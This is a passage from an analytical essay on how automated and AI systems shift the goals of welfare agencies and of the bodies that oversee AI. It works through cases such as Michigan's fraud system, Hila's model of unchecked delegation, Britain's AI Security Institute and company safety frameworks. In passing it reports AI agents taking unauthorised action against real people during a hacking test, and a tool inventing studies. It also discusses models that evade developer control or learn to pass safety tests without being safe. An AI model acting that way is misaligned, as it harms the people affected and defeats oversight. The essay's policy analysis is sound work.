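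| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Any recorded sign of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% |

The first difference is large, but the second, on the trial's main outcome, is not statistically significant. The two groups may also have differed in ways the records did not capture, such as whether someone was already facing eviction. Dedyaev says preliminary assessments showed a substantial reduction in homelessness, but these results do not support a claim that strong.

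He chose Los Angeles to test where the ratchet stops because the conditions for drift seemed to be present. California had spent $24 billion on homelessness in five years while the number of homeless people kept rising. Yet none of his six measures moved toward control in four years. He credits four features of the programme: the county bears the consequences of errors, people make the decisions after seeing the model's predictions, no law makes anyone's rights depend on those predictions, and outside researchers evaluate the results.

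The unit's inability to fine people or reclaim the money may explain most of this, because it leaves the unit with no recoveries to put in a budget. Legislators who lost patience with the unit would probably cut its funding, and Dedyaev's measures of drift toward control might not capture that.

Los Angeles also shows that officials can publicise support. The county's chief analytics officer called the unit "a powerful model" (Los Angeles County, 2025), and the head of the California Policy Lab told LAist that 90 per cent of people complete the programme and remain housed. That figure is easy to produce and sounds impressive, but it has no comparison group, and most of these people would have stayed housed without help. It shares some of the weakness of New York's $36 billion, although Los Angeles is at least running a trial that could correct it.

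### Washington, Illinois and Allegheny County

Washington State's system identifies risks for young people leaving foster care so that the state can support them. Its design document records which kind of error the designers deliberately chose to accept. The legislature strengthened the system's support goal in 2018 and again in 2022, when it also added funding. Both were ordinary acts and cost little.

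Dedyaev classes these acts as outside interventions. This makes his claim about routine politics hard to refute, because he counts a legislature's budget pressure as routine politics but a helpful law from the same legislature as an exception. Still, Washington's acts reinforced a system that already favoured support, so they do not show that a legislature could reform a system like MiDAS as easily.

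Illinois uses an algorithm to assign health plans to people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, who do not choose one themselves. They cannot easily leave the assigned plan after 90 days. Dedyaev reports a move toward control here because the law authorised the arrangement more firmly as the state extended it to about 80 per cent of recipients. But he found that punitive measures did not dominate the state's public reporting, and he concludes that his explanation applies only to systems that impose sanctions. Something else must then have caused the change in Illinois, and automatic enrolment is a much milder kind of control than a fraud penalty.

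Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016 to help staff screen reports about children. According to Dedyaev, nine years of evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny did not change any of his six measures. But he also writes that the county's public reporting shifted toward support in the tool's second phase. Public reporting is one of the six measures, so the statements are hard to reconcile unless the shift was too small to change its score. If the shift was real and nobody compelled it, it would be a small counterexample to the ratchet.

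### Drift, or an old purpose made stronger?

Only three of the six systems moved toward control, and one of those cases, Michigan, is doubtful. Even if all three are sound, they are weak evidence of a general tendency, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go toward control one time in eight.

Dedyaev also chose each case for the part of the ratchet it could illustrate, which makes his tests less demanding than they look. He acknowledges that disputes leave more documents than quiet changes do. This probably favours his theory, since an agency that becomes more generous rarely ends up in court. The IRS, for example, cut its audits of low-income families by about three-quarters in seven years without a court order, although it had faced public criticism and received extra money.

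Dedyaev coded all the cases himself and published his codebook so that others could check the scores. A second coder might well have scored MiDAS as a control system from its first day. Dedyaev also writes that both unemployment systems emerged from the pandemic, although MiDAS was more than six years old when the pandemic began. His argument that a crisis only speeds up the drift relies on that pairing, so it needs a different comparison.

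A more basic problem is that the indicator Dedyaev considers decisive, who paid for errors, changed little by his own account once each of the six systems was established. He does report drift in what the systems did, how people could appeal and how the law treated the output. But his evidence explains why Los Angeles and Michigan differed from the beginning much better than it shows that support turns into control.

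Dedyaev acknowledges that welfare combined help with discipline long before computers. Michigan and New York had always been supposed to refuse fraudulent claims as well as pay honest ones, and the 2011 audit documents the pressure on Michigan to do so. Their working goals may have shifted if managers began to value fraud findings more than correct payments. The growth of Michigan's penalty fund makes this a reasonable suspicion, but the fund could also have grown because software made fraud findings easier to produce. Distinguishing between these explanations would require budget requests or promotion criteria from before 2013.

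The attribution test also counts against a technological explanation, and Dedyaev would agree. He found that similar risk models in Allegheny County, Washington and Los Angeles had very different consequences for the people they scored, and he attributes the difference to institutional choices. In Michigan, software mainly added scale by letting the agency search six years of old claims and issue 40,195 fraud findings without having an investigator review any of them.

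## Who exercises judgment: caseworkers, system designers and language models

Almost 10,000 of Michigan's wrong fraud findings involved an investigator as well as the computer, which raises the question of what officials contribute when software has already assessed a case.

### From the front line to the design office

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, social workers and other front-line officials make policy as well as carry it out, because their individual decisions add up to the policy the public gets. Their rules are often ambiguous or contradictory, and they have too little time for all their cases, so they have to decide what the rules mean in each one.

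Officials do not always use their discretion to serve their mandate. Lipsky also described overworked officials who rationed their help and favoured the people who were easiest to deal with, a form of goal displacement that does not depend on computers. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) point out in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that courts and auditors also find it harder to supervise decisions that vary from case to case. Rigid rules make decisions more predictable, but they have drawbacks too. For example, police officers who must always make an arrest will do so even when it causes harm.

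The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers were moving this discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. In their account, a street-level bureaucracy first becomes a "screen-level" one, in which officials still decide but a computer form narrows their options. It then becomes a "system-level" one, in which software decides routine cases, as it did with Dutch student grants and traffic fines. The designers then have the power to interpret the law, much as Danish drafters now settle in advance what a caseworker might once have judged.

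This move matters for an institution's goals because the people who handle cases are often the first to see that a rule misses its purpose. Michigan switched off its automated fraud findings after employees warned that there were too many. But four Universal Credit claimants had to go to court because no official had the authority to correct their awards. A designer could have fixed either problem more easily, but only after learning about it.

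Managers may not notice a loss of discretion. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of Dutch subsidy allocation, in which a monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they used. A manager who relied on those records could not have distinguished a caseworker who applied the rule mechanically from one who spent an hour fitting it to the case.

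Goldsmith and Yang think that AI redistributes discretion rather than removing it, because officials still have to deal with whatever the software leaves uncertain. One of their examples is SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public procurement. Civil servants investigate the alerts and can overrule them, but this preserves their judgment mainly for the contracts that the system flags. If SALER misses a type of fraud, the people best able to recognise it may never review the contracts involved.

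### Do people still correct the computer?

Many governments answer such worries by requiring a human to review automated decisions. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 of these policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also thought the requirement made flawed software easier to defend, since an agency could point to the official who was supposed to catch the errors. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

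Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested one common explanation, that people defer to computers, in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. The 605 participants in the first experiment and the 904 in the second were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither greater deference to algorithms nor the effect of stereotypes. The researchers suspected that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. These results do not refute Green, because officials who trust a computer no more than a colleague can still miss the mistakes of both.

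Both studies are mainly about software that produces a score or a recommendation. A language model, an AI system that can read and write ordinary text, also supplies fluent reasons. Hila compares these reasons to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that prove nothing because the sender loses nothing by sending them. A well-written but wrong summary looks much like a correct one, so the reader has to work out which is which.

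There is some evidence that people do less of this work when they trust the model. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people in 2025 who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The answers were self-reported, and the survey cannot show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first. Goldsmith and Yang draw on more hopeful studies, including one by Law and Varanasi (2025), in which workers in several sectors took on a new responsibility for verifying or overriding the AI's output. But workers who accept that responsibility may still miss errors, and an agency needs to know how many errors its staff catch.

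*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from the standard rule only a limited number of times, perhaps because housing is scarce or a supervisor would object. Suppose she has two cases left and can depart from the rule in only one. In half of all cases the rule already gives the best result, and in the other half a departure would do an average of 10 units of good (an invented figure). Saving the departure for the last case would therefore do 5 units of good on average, so she should use it now only if it would do more than that. If it would do only 4, she will knowingly let the rule's mistake stand, so a count of her corrections would miss some of the mistakes she noticed.

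Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern in favour of a service more often when places in it had recently opened up. They also departed from the pattern more on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past assignments, so these departures were not corrections of a computer's advice. But the reasoning applies to any official with a limited ability to object. A low rate of corrections may mean that the software is accurate, or that staff are saving their objections for the worst cases, so an agency that reported it as proof of accuracy would be using a poor proxy.

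### What changes when software can read

Earlier automation needed orderly data. It worked well for repetitive processes but badly with free-form letters and varied supporting documents, and it could not deal with complex cases, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin et al., 2026), a study by French government inspectors. These limits created much of the pressure to simplify law.

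Suppose a claimant misses a deadline and writes that she was in hospital and that the sister who usually opens her post was abroad. A form with a box for "illness" would capture only part of this. To automate the decision, a legislature might replace "good reason for delay" with "hospital stay of at least seven days", which would exclude someone who was in hospital for five. A language model can read the letter, compare it with the hospital's records and earlier decisions, and draft a decision that addresses what she wrote, so the law could keep its original wording.

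A second reason for optimism is that software could also make it cheaper to read letters, explain decisions and prepare for visits. In the worked model of the benefits agency, priorities drifted toward payroll comparisons because automation had made them much cheaper than home visits. Making the neglected tasks cheaper would weaken that pull. Goldsmith and Yang add that officials without technical training can question a generative system in ordinary language, refine its answers and leave a record of how they reached a decision. That record might show the discretion that the Dutch monitoring system left out.

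Only some of the judgment would return to the caseworker, however. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI agent that compiles evidence for officials makes many small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it. If the summary of the claimant's letter leaves out the sister, the caseworker may reject the claim without knowing there was anything to weigh. Bovens and Zouridis could identify the designers who had turned a statute into code, and a court could examine the rule they had written. When a language model leaves out the sister, there is no such rule to examine. The omission results from the model's training and instructions together, and it may not happen with the next letter.

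### Lost expertise and bypassed decisions

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) reject the optimistic case almost entirely. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI damages institutions such as courts, universities and government agencies even when people use it as its makers intended.

Part of Hartzog and Silbey's argument is that replacing officials with AI harms an institution whether the software is right or wrong. In their account, officials learn their work by doing it, adapt what they know to new circumstances, and pass it on to their successors. Once AI seems good enough, financial pressure leads the institution to replace some of these people. If the software is right, the remaining staff get less practice and their skills fade. If it is wrong, they spend their time finding and repairing its mistakes, or fail to find them.

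They also argue that AI bypasses decisions that people ought to make openly. When an insurer uses software to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn that her care has become more expensive but not whether there was a good reason. Staff also lose the chance to consider a rule, adapt it or resist it. This loss bears most directly on the institution's goals, because an institution usually finds out that a rule has stopped serving its purpose when someone who has to apply it objects.

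Some of their claims are about what AI cannot do, such as produce original ideas, and such claims quickly become outdated. The argument about expertise does not depend on them. If anything, better software strengthens that argument, because an agency has less reason to train people whose judgment it rarely needs.

But Hartzog and Silbey treat the damage as inevitable, which their argument does not show. They consider a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that agencies keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify the software, and use AI only where it does not undermine the agency's legitimacy. They reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly tend to weaken such protections. That is often true, but it applies equally to the rules Hartzog and Silbey want in order to limit the spread of AI. They also concede that many institutions were already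 slow, expensive and distrusted. A claimant facing a year's wait for an expert decision may reasonably prefer a slightly less expert one next week.

### Hila's model of delegation without checking

Hartzog and Silbey blame temptation for careless use of AI. In Hila's model, even careful people could come to use AI carelessly, because the burden of checking falls on the person who does it while much of the benefit goes to others.

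Imagine a housing office and a benefits office that share case files. Both use AI to write summaries, and each has to decide whether to check its summaries before filing them. Checking costs an office 3 units of staff time, and it makes the shared files more reliable, which is worth 2 units to each office. The payoffs to the housing office are as follows:

| | Benefits office checks | Benefits office does not check |
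|---|---|---|
| Housing office checks | 1 | −1 |
| Housing office does not check | 2 | 0 |

If both offices check, each gains 2 from its own work and 2 from the other's but loses 3 by checking, which leaves 1. If only the benefits office checks, the housing office still gets 2. Each office is better off by 1 if it doesn't check, whatever the other does. So neither checks, and both get 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hila gives the order of the four payoffs but no numbers, so these are only an illustration.

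Hila adds that the pressure can grow as more people delegate. In the model, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus for doing what others do, which rises with the number of users. Suppose ten offices delegate, quality is 10, effort is 2, and the bonus is 0.05 per office. The benefit to each office is 10/2 + 10 × 0.05, or 5.5. If a hundred offices delegate and unchecked errors lower the quality to 6, the benefit is 6/2 + 100 × 0.05, or 8. Delegating has become more attractive even though its results are worse, and an office that still checks everything will look slow.

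Hila considers other outcomes possible too. A minority of users who care about accuracy may keep checking, and people who talk to each other may agree on standards. Institutions can also change the payoffs. In the example, any penalty above 1 for failing to check would make checking the better choice. If auditors examined only one file in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on how officials behave. It fits separate offices better than a single office, where a manager can order staff to check. Nobody's goals change in the model, since both offices would still prefer reliable files. Preferences also stay fixed in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, in which measurable work crowds out other work.

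Hila's model gives a more worrying result when combined with the argument about expertise. Suppose that after some years without practice, staff need 5 units of time to check a summary properly instead of 3. If both offices check, each gets 4 − 5, or −1, which is worse than the 0 each gets if neither checks. There is no longer a dilemma, because both offices would agree to abolish the checks. They might value accuracy as much as ever, so this would still count as reallocation, but it would be hard to reverse once the people who knew how to check had left.

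### Evidence from French administrations

The French prime minister's office commissioned Cunéo and colleagues to find out how much time AI could save the state. They held more than 120 interviews and concentrated on language models and AI agents. Some of their findings support the optimists. A centre in Haute-Savoie that checks 30,000 to 40,000 personnel decisions by local authorities each year began using AI to analyse them first. This freed 20 per cent of the team's time, which they now spend advising the authorities, and fewer staff leave. An interior ministry tool transcribes interviews with child victims so that officers can concentrate on the child. In both cases, reducing paperwork left staff freer to do work that requires judgment.

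Another system drafts replies to people's comments about public services. Officials can change the wording and remain responsible for it. The average response time fell from 19 days to three, and the share of users who found the reply useful rose from 57 to 68 per cent, which suggests that text produced with little effort can still be good. Neither figure shows how often officials corrected a draft, or whether anyone fixed the problems people had complained about.

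Some evidence also supports the pessimists. A professional association found in September 2025 that 40 per cent of local authority staff used AI tools without permission. Staff who hide their use may still check it carefully in private, but they cannot easily agree with colleagues on how to check it, and Hila expects standards to fall without such agreement. The inspectors insist that administrations cannot delegate responsibility for a public decision, and so must organise systematic human oversight, sometimes by at least two officials. Green's findings suggest that this requirement will achieve little unless someone tests whether the officials catch mistakes.

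It is harder to tell whether administrations start from their needs or from the available tools. Cunéo and colleagues write that the introduction of generative AI is based primarily on the needs of each sector, and they give examples of tools that officials helped to design. But much of their other evidence suggests that administrations start from the tools. Projects are mostly led by digital departments rather than by the people responsible for the policy, and senior managers often set no explicit objectives. Ministries reported from 0 to 74 AI tools at the trial stage, and differences in need can't easily explain so wide a range. Cunéo and colleagues also cite estimates that 70 to 95 per cent of AI trials, in companies as well as governments, never lead to a working service, partly because they lack clear objectives.

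A project without an objective is an obvious candidate for reverse adaptation, because its users can decide afterwards that its purpose was whatever it turned out to do well. This would be hard to prove with the documentation test, which needs a record of the earlier goal. But many of these trials may have been cheap experiments, and officials may have abandoned the ones that met no need, which would be a sensible way to learn about a new technology.

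The way the state measures success could push projects towards saving staff and time. According to Cunéo and colleagues, MAREVA 2, the French government's method for evaluating large digital projects, counts only gains in staff and deadlines. It would count the 20 per cent of time freed in Haute-Savoie, but not the quality of the advice given in that time. The inspectors want a broader method with indicators tied to each project's objectives, and they want users to help evaluate the results.

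Older forms of automation also remain attractive for checking claims. French social security bodies have prioritized using models to search their own data. The family benefits fund, for example, uses one to score each case for the risk of overpayment or fraud and decide which cases staff should audit. The health insurance fund and some others have recently adopted generative AI too. An agency's priorities will therefore depend on both language models and the older tools, which were already good at finding suspicious claims.

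### Tests that leave out public work

An agency choosing a language model for casework will find little evidence of which models are fit for it. Rystrøm and colleagues screened more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) suited to AI agents in government. They wanted a benchmark to follow a whole process, use realistic tasks, concern public-sector work, and report both cost and fairness. None of the papers met all these criteria. Only 1.9 per cent reported any measure of fairness, and 20.7 per cent reported cost.

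The researchers used a language model to classify the papers and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54. The labels matched poorly on whether a benchmark followed a whole process. The model also applied a narrower definition of public-sector work than the researchers did, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The finding that fairness measures are rare is more reliable, because the labels mostly matched on that question.

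The demand for whole processes also has a practical basis. Studies of the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS have criticised the systems' designers for concentrating on the decision itself and neglecting the steps before and after it. A model could score well at deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline, but still work badly in an office where nobody had forwarded her letter.

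Rystrøm and colleagues hypothesize that benchmark designers follow "paths of least resistance", such as using whatever data is easy to get. Their hypothesis is about researchers, not agencies. But if it is right, an agency that bought the system with the best scores would be choosing partly based on which tasks were easy to turn into tests.

### Is AI still better at some kinds of work?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a gap between easily verified and open-ended tasks. In their early tests, leading AI agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that the gap exists in research. But a benefits letter is much shorter and more routine than a research project, and a model that cannot write a publishable paper may still read the letter well.

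Some casework decisions are harder to check than others. An official can verify a payroll comparison by looking at two numbers. To verify that a claimant had a good reason for her delay, the official has to read the letter and think about it, and a second official might disagree. Better software can make the first assessment as easy as a payroll comparison without making it as easy to check. The French inspectors' figures on jobs suggest a similar divide across the public workforce. They used ratings from the International Labour Organization to class 20 per cent of public employees as exposed to AI, mainly in office work, and 47 per cent, including police officers and most school teachers, as having mostly unexposed tasks. The ratings identify tasks AI might perform but don't measure how well it would perform them.

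In the worked model, the cost of checking could keep the agency's work weighted toward payroll comparisons. Suppose the agency spends 50 on comparisons and 50 on letters, and AI cuts the cost of each comparison or letter from 10 to 1. If an official then spends another 4 checking the assessment of each letter, the agency can handle 50 comparisons and 10 letters. That is twice as many letters as before, but comparisons still make up 83 per cent of the cases, and managers who learn their priorities from the count would still come to favour them. If the agency stops checking, it can handle 50 of each. The costs are then equal, as the optimists hoped, but only because no official judges the letters.

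The obvious compromise is to check a sample. If officials check one letter in ten, the average cost per letter is 1.4, and the agency can handle about 36 letters for the same money. Claimants would have seven times as many letters considered as before automation. But officials would read only three or four of them, down from five, so they would have fewer chances to notice that the rule was not serving its purpose.

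## Whether the bodies that oversee AI follow what can be tested

Much less evidence exists about the bodies that oversee AI itself than about welfare and tax offices. Britain opened the first government institute for testing advanced AI only in November 2023, and outsiders have seen nothing like the internal emails that the Robodebt inquiries published. They can mostly compare only what these bodies have written about themselves.

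A body that oversees AI might come to care most about the risks it knows how to test. If it uses AI in its own work, as benefit and tax offices have begun to use language models, it might also come to accept whatever standard of work the AI delivers. Showing the first change would require evidence about what the body looks for, while showing the second would require evidence about how well it does its job.

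### Britain's institute before and after its new name

The British government set out its original plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was supposed to test models and develop ways of measuring "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society. The department also warned that evaluations might have fundamental limits, and said the institute would not declare any system safe.

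In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would deal with. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse. But he kept the possibility that danger might come from the models themselves, rather than only from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, makes a closer comparison possible:

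| Planned area of testing in 2023 | Work in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities that help criminals or attackers | Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse |
| Effects on society, including bias, privacy and trust in institutions | Societal resilience and human influence, without a focus on bias |
| Strength of safeguards | A team that analyses safeguards |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems |

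Bias is the only topic that has clearly been dropped. AISI said it chose its priorities by how severe a harm could be, how much advanced AI would worsen it, and whether a government body was the right one to work on it, but it did not list ease of testing as a criterion.

*Navigating the uncharted*, from the AI Security Institute in summer 2025, is direct evidence that feasibility affects what an overseer studies, although one of the harms it prioritises, emotional dependence, is not easy to measure. In it, the team that studies AI's effects on society explained that it would focus on serious harms it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". It started with overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The labour market and the spread of information were among the wider risks that it only wanted to monitor.

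Since the renaming, the AI Security Institute has published about 70 blog posts. At least seven measure how well AI models can hack. Another five study effects on people, such as how well chatbots persuade, whether they mislead voters and how much they raise productivity at work. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 70 is about bias, and neither are the 25 or so posts from before the renaming. That gives some support to what the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted in 2025, that its focus had been on security from the start.

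The posts on persuasion and voters suggest a subtler narrowing. In 2023 the government wanted to know how AI would affect democracy and trust in institutions. An experiment can show whether talking to a chatbot changes someone's opinion, but not whether a country's citizens will trust its courts less in ten years. If AISI eventually treats the experiment as an answer to the larger question, a proxy will have replaced the goal. So far it may just have started with the part it could study. The blog is also an imperfect guide to AISI's priorities, because the institute keeps some work secret, including most details about dangerous science.

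### The American institute and the meaning of "demonstrable"

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. In its 2024 strategy, NIST gave the institute two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

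According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This comes close to limiting its mandate to risks that can be tested. A risk that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as a future system escaping human control, does not fit easily. The wording leaves room for other risks, but the department mentioned covert and malicious behaviour only when discussing AI from America's adversaries.

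The department also gave CAISI two tasks that had little to do with safety, comparing American AI with foreign AI and protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported one of the first results, that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that a newer DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the frontier.

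This only partly fits Winner's pattern, in which an organisation searches for a mission to match its capabilities. CAISI's staff already knew how to run models through benchmarks, and ranking countries was an obvious second use for that skill, but they took it up because politicians asked them to. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the administration had ordered the DeepSeek comparison, and Lutnick used the results to announce that American AI dominates.

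CAISI also still addresses the difficulties of testing. It lists guidance on the statistical validity of evaluations and a review of the challenges of monitoring AI after release, when people use it in ways that testers did not anticipate. Chris MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new name as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

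The international network that connects these institutes also changed its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. This change is more revealing because it replaced a goal, safety, with only the means of pursuing one. The members may just have wanted a name that the American government would accept, and a network of testing bodies can reasonably specialise in testing. Still, the members could now describe the network's purpose as measurement without saying what the measurements should achieve.

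### Why politics explains more than testability

Both governments had political reasons to talk less about safety when they renamed these bodies. Fortune (2025) observed that Kyle's message closely resembled that of US Vice President JD Vance, who had criticised risk-averse attitudes to AI at a summit in Paris the same week. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", although his department had just announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias.

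The best evidence against a technological explanation is that Britain dropped bias and kept loss of control, which is much harder to test. Bias is one of the easier AI risks to test, since researchers can give a model the same case with different names and compare the answers. An institute that chose its subjects by how easily it could test them would have kept bias and dropped loss of control.

Access also limits what AISI can examine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute went 17 days without its usual access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI use its expertise to build up the British industry that checks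 AI systems for customers, which the government thinks could be worth almost £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would take a deliberate political decision to widen the institute's mandate. If ministers took that decision mainly to keep a talented team busy, it would resemble Winner's NASA example much more closely than anything AISI has done so far.

The strongest evidence that AISI still cares about what it cannot test is a warning it sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the warning on 30 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AISI also said there was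 "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The money may still go mostly to what can be tested. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the amount for each. A breakdown of AISI's spending by type of risk, from 2023 onward, would be better evidence of its working goal than its name or its letters.

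### What companies and state laws measure

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which specify the capabilities they look for in a new model and the precautions they take if they find them. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made testability an explicit condition for tracking a category of risk. The company must be able to build tests that closely follow the danger, and the potential harm must be plausible, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Others, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, became subjects for research.

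OpenAI also removed persuasion from its tracked categories in that version and said it would handle it through other policies. Difficulty of testing is a doubtful explanation here too, because AISI published a large experiment on persuasion in *Science* eight months later. The requirement that a harm be sudden or irreversible may have mattered more, since it tends to exclude gradual harms, however well they are measured.

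Some thresholds don't depend on a test result. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Companies can therefore write rules that require a decision before the measurements are conclusive.

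American state laws mostly leave the choice of measurements to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control, even though nobody has an accepted test for how likely that is. A slow loss of trust in courts or newspapers falls outside the definition because it is not a single incident.

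New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is harder to judge whether those were the right tests, and a clean audit could make people less likely to ask.

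These laws partly remedy this by requiring developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A company must report a serious enough failure even if it never thought to test for it. But this works only for harms that occur as distinct events. There would be no clear day on which to report that officials had become too dependent on AI, or that a few companies had acquired too much power, a danger British ministers mentioned when they founded their institute.

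### The case for starting with testable risks

The risks it can test are a sensible place for a new institute to start. Its founders wanted to move the discussion of AI risk from speculation toward evidence. A team that spent its first three years trying to define trust in institutions might have had nothing to tell ministers about hacking, which turned out to be an urgent problem. Testing also gives officials results that companies and other governments can repeat, unlike an expert's general sense of alarm.

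Tests can even reveal risks that they were not designed to find. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during what the AI Security Institute (AISI) called a routine test of hacking ability. AISI disclosed the incident, built simulations to see whether other models would do the same, and investigated the cause. The incident led AISI to broaden its goal from measuring what a model could do to studying what it was inclined to do, which is harder to measure and probably more important.

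AISI has also tried to correct for the weaknesses of convenient tests. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated evaluations of hacking ability, but its staff found that these often underestimated what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so they brought in specialists to probe the models by hand. An agency that valued its evaluations for their own sake would have had little reason to do this extra work.

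The reply is weaker where a test is supposed to give advance warning. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in ability before it happened. If he is right, a series of reassuring results is weak evidence about the next model. An overseer may still see each result as progress, and so see less and less reason to prepare for the tests themselves to fail.

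In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the goal of understanding. The proxy used to work because a person generally had to understand a problem deeply to solve it. AI has weakened that connection, much as a model might learn to pass a safety test without being safe. The medalists were criticising AI companies for using famous problems as benchmarks, so their declaration is not evidence that mathematicians' own goals have shifted. It does show that leading members of a profession can notice a proxy replacing a goal and object publicly.

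### When regulators do their own work with AI

The evidence about accepting lower standards is thinner still and comes mainly from press reports and official announcements. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department oversees self-driving cars, so it regulates AI as well as using it. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff they did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. He expected Gemini to produce a draft in about 20 minutes and wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days. Some employees were alarmed because the department's rules are supposed to keep aircraft and pipelines safe.

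This statement about quality is unusually frank, but it is not yet evidence of reverse adaptation. Zerzan lowered the standard before the department had much experience with the tool, and the administration already wanted to change many regulations quickly. Showing that the software had changed the department's goals would require finding later officials who were in no such hurry but still judged a rule by how fast it was produced. Courts may prevent such a change, since they can strike down a regulation that an agency cannot justify.

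The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices that contain AI as well as medicines, also emphasised speed. In May 2025 it quoted a reviewer who said that AI let him do in minutes some tasks that used to take three days. The next month it gave its staff a language model called Elsa. In July, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies, so they had to check its work. The commissioner, Marty Makary, answered that he had not heard those concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa.

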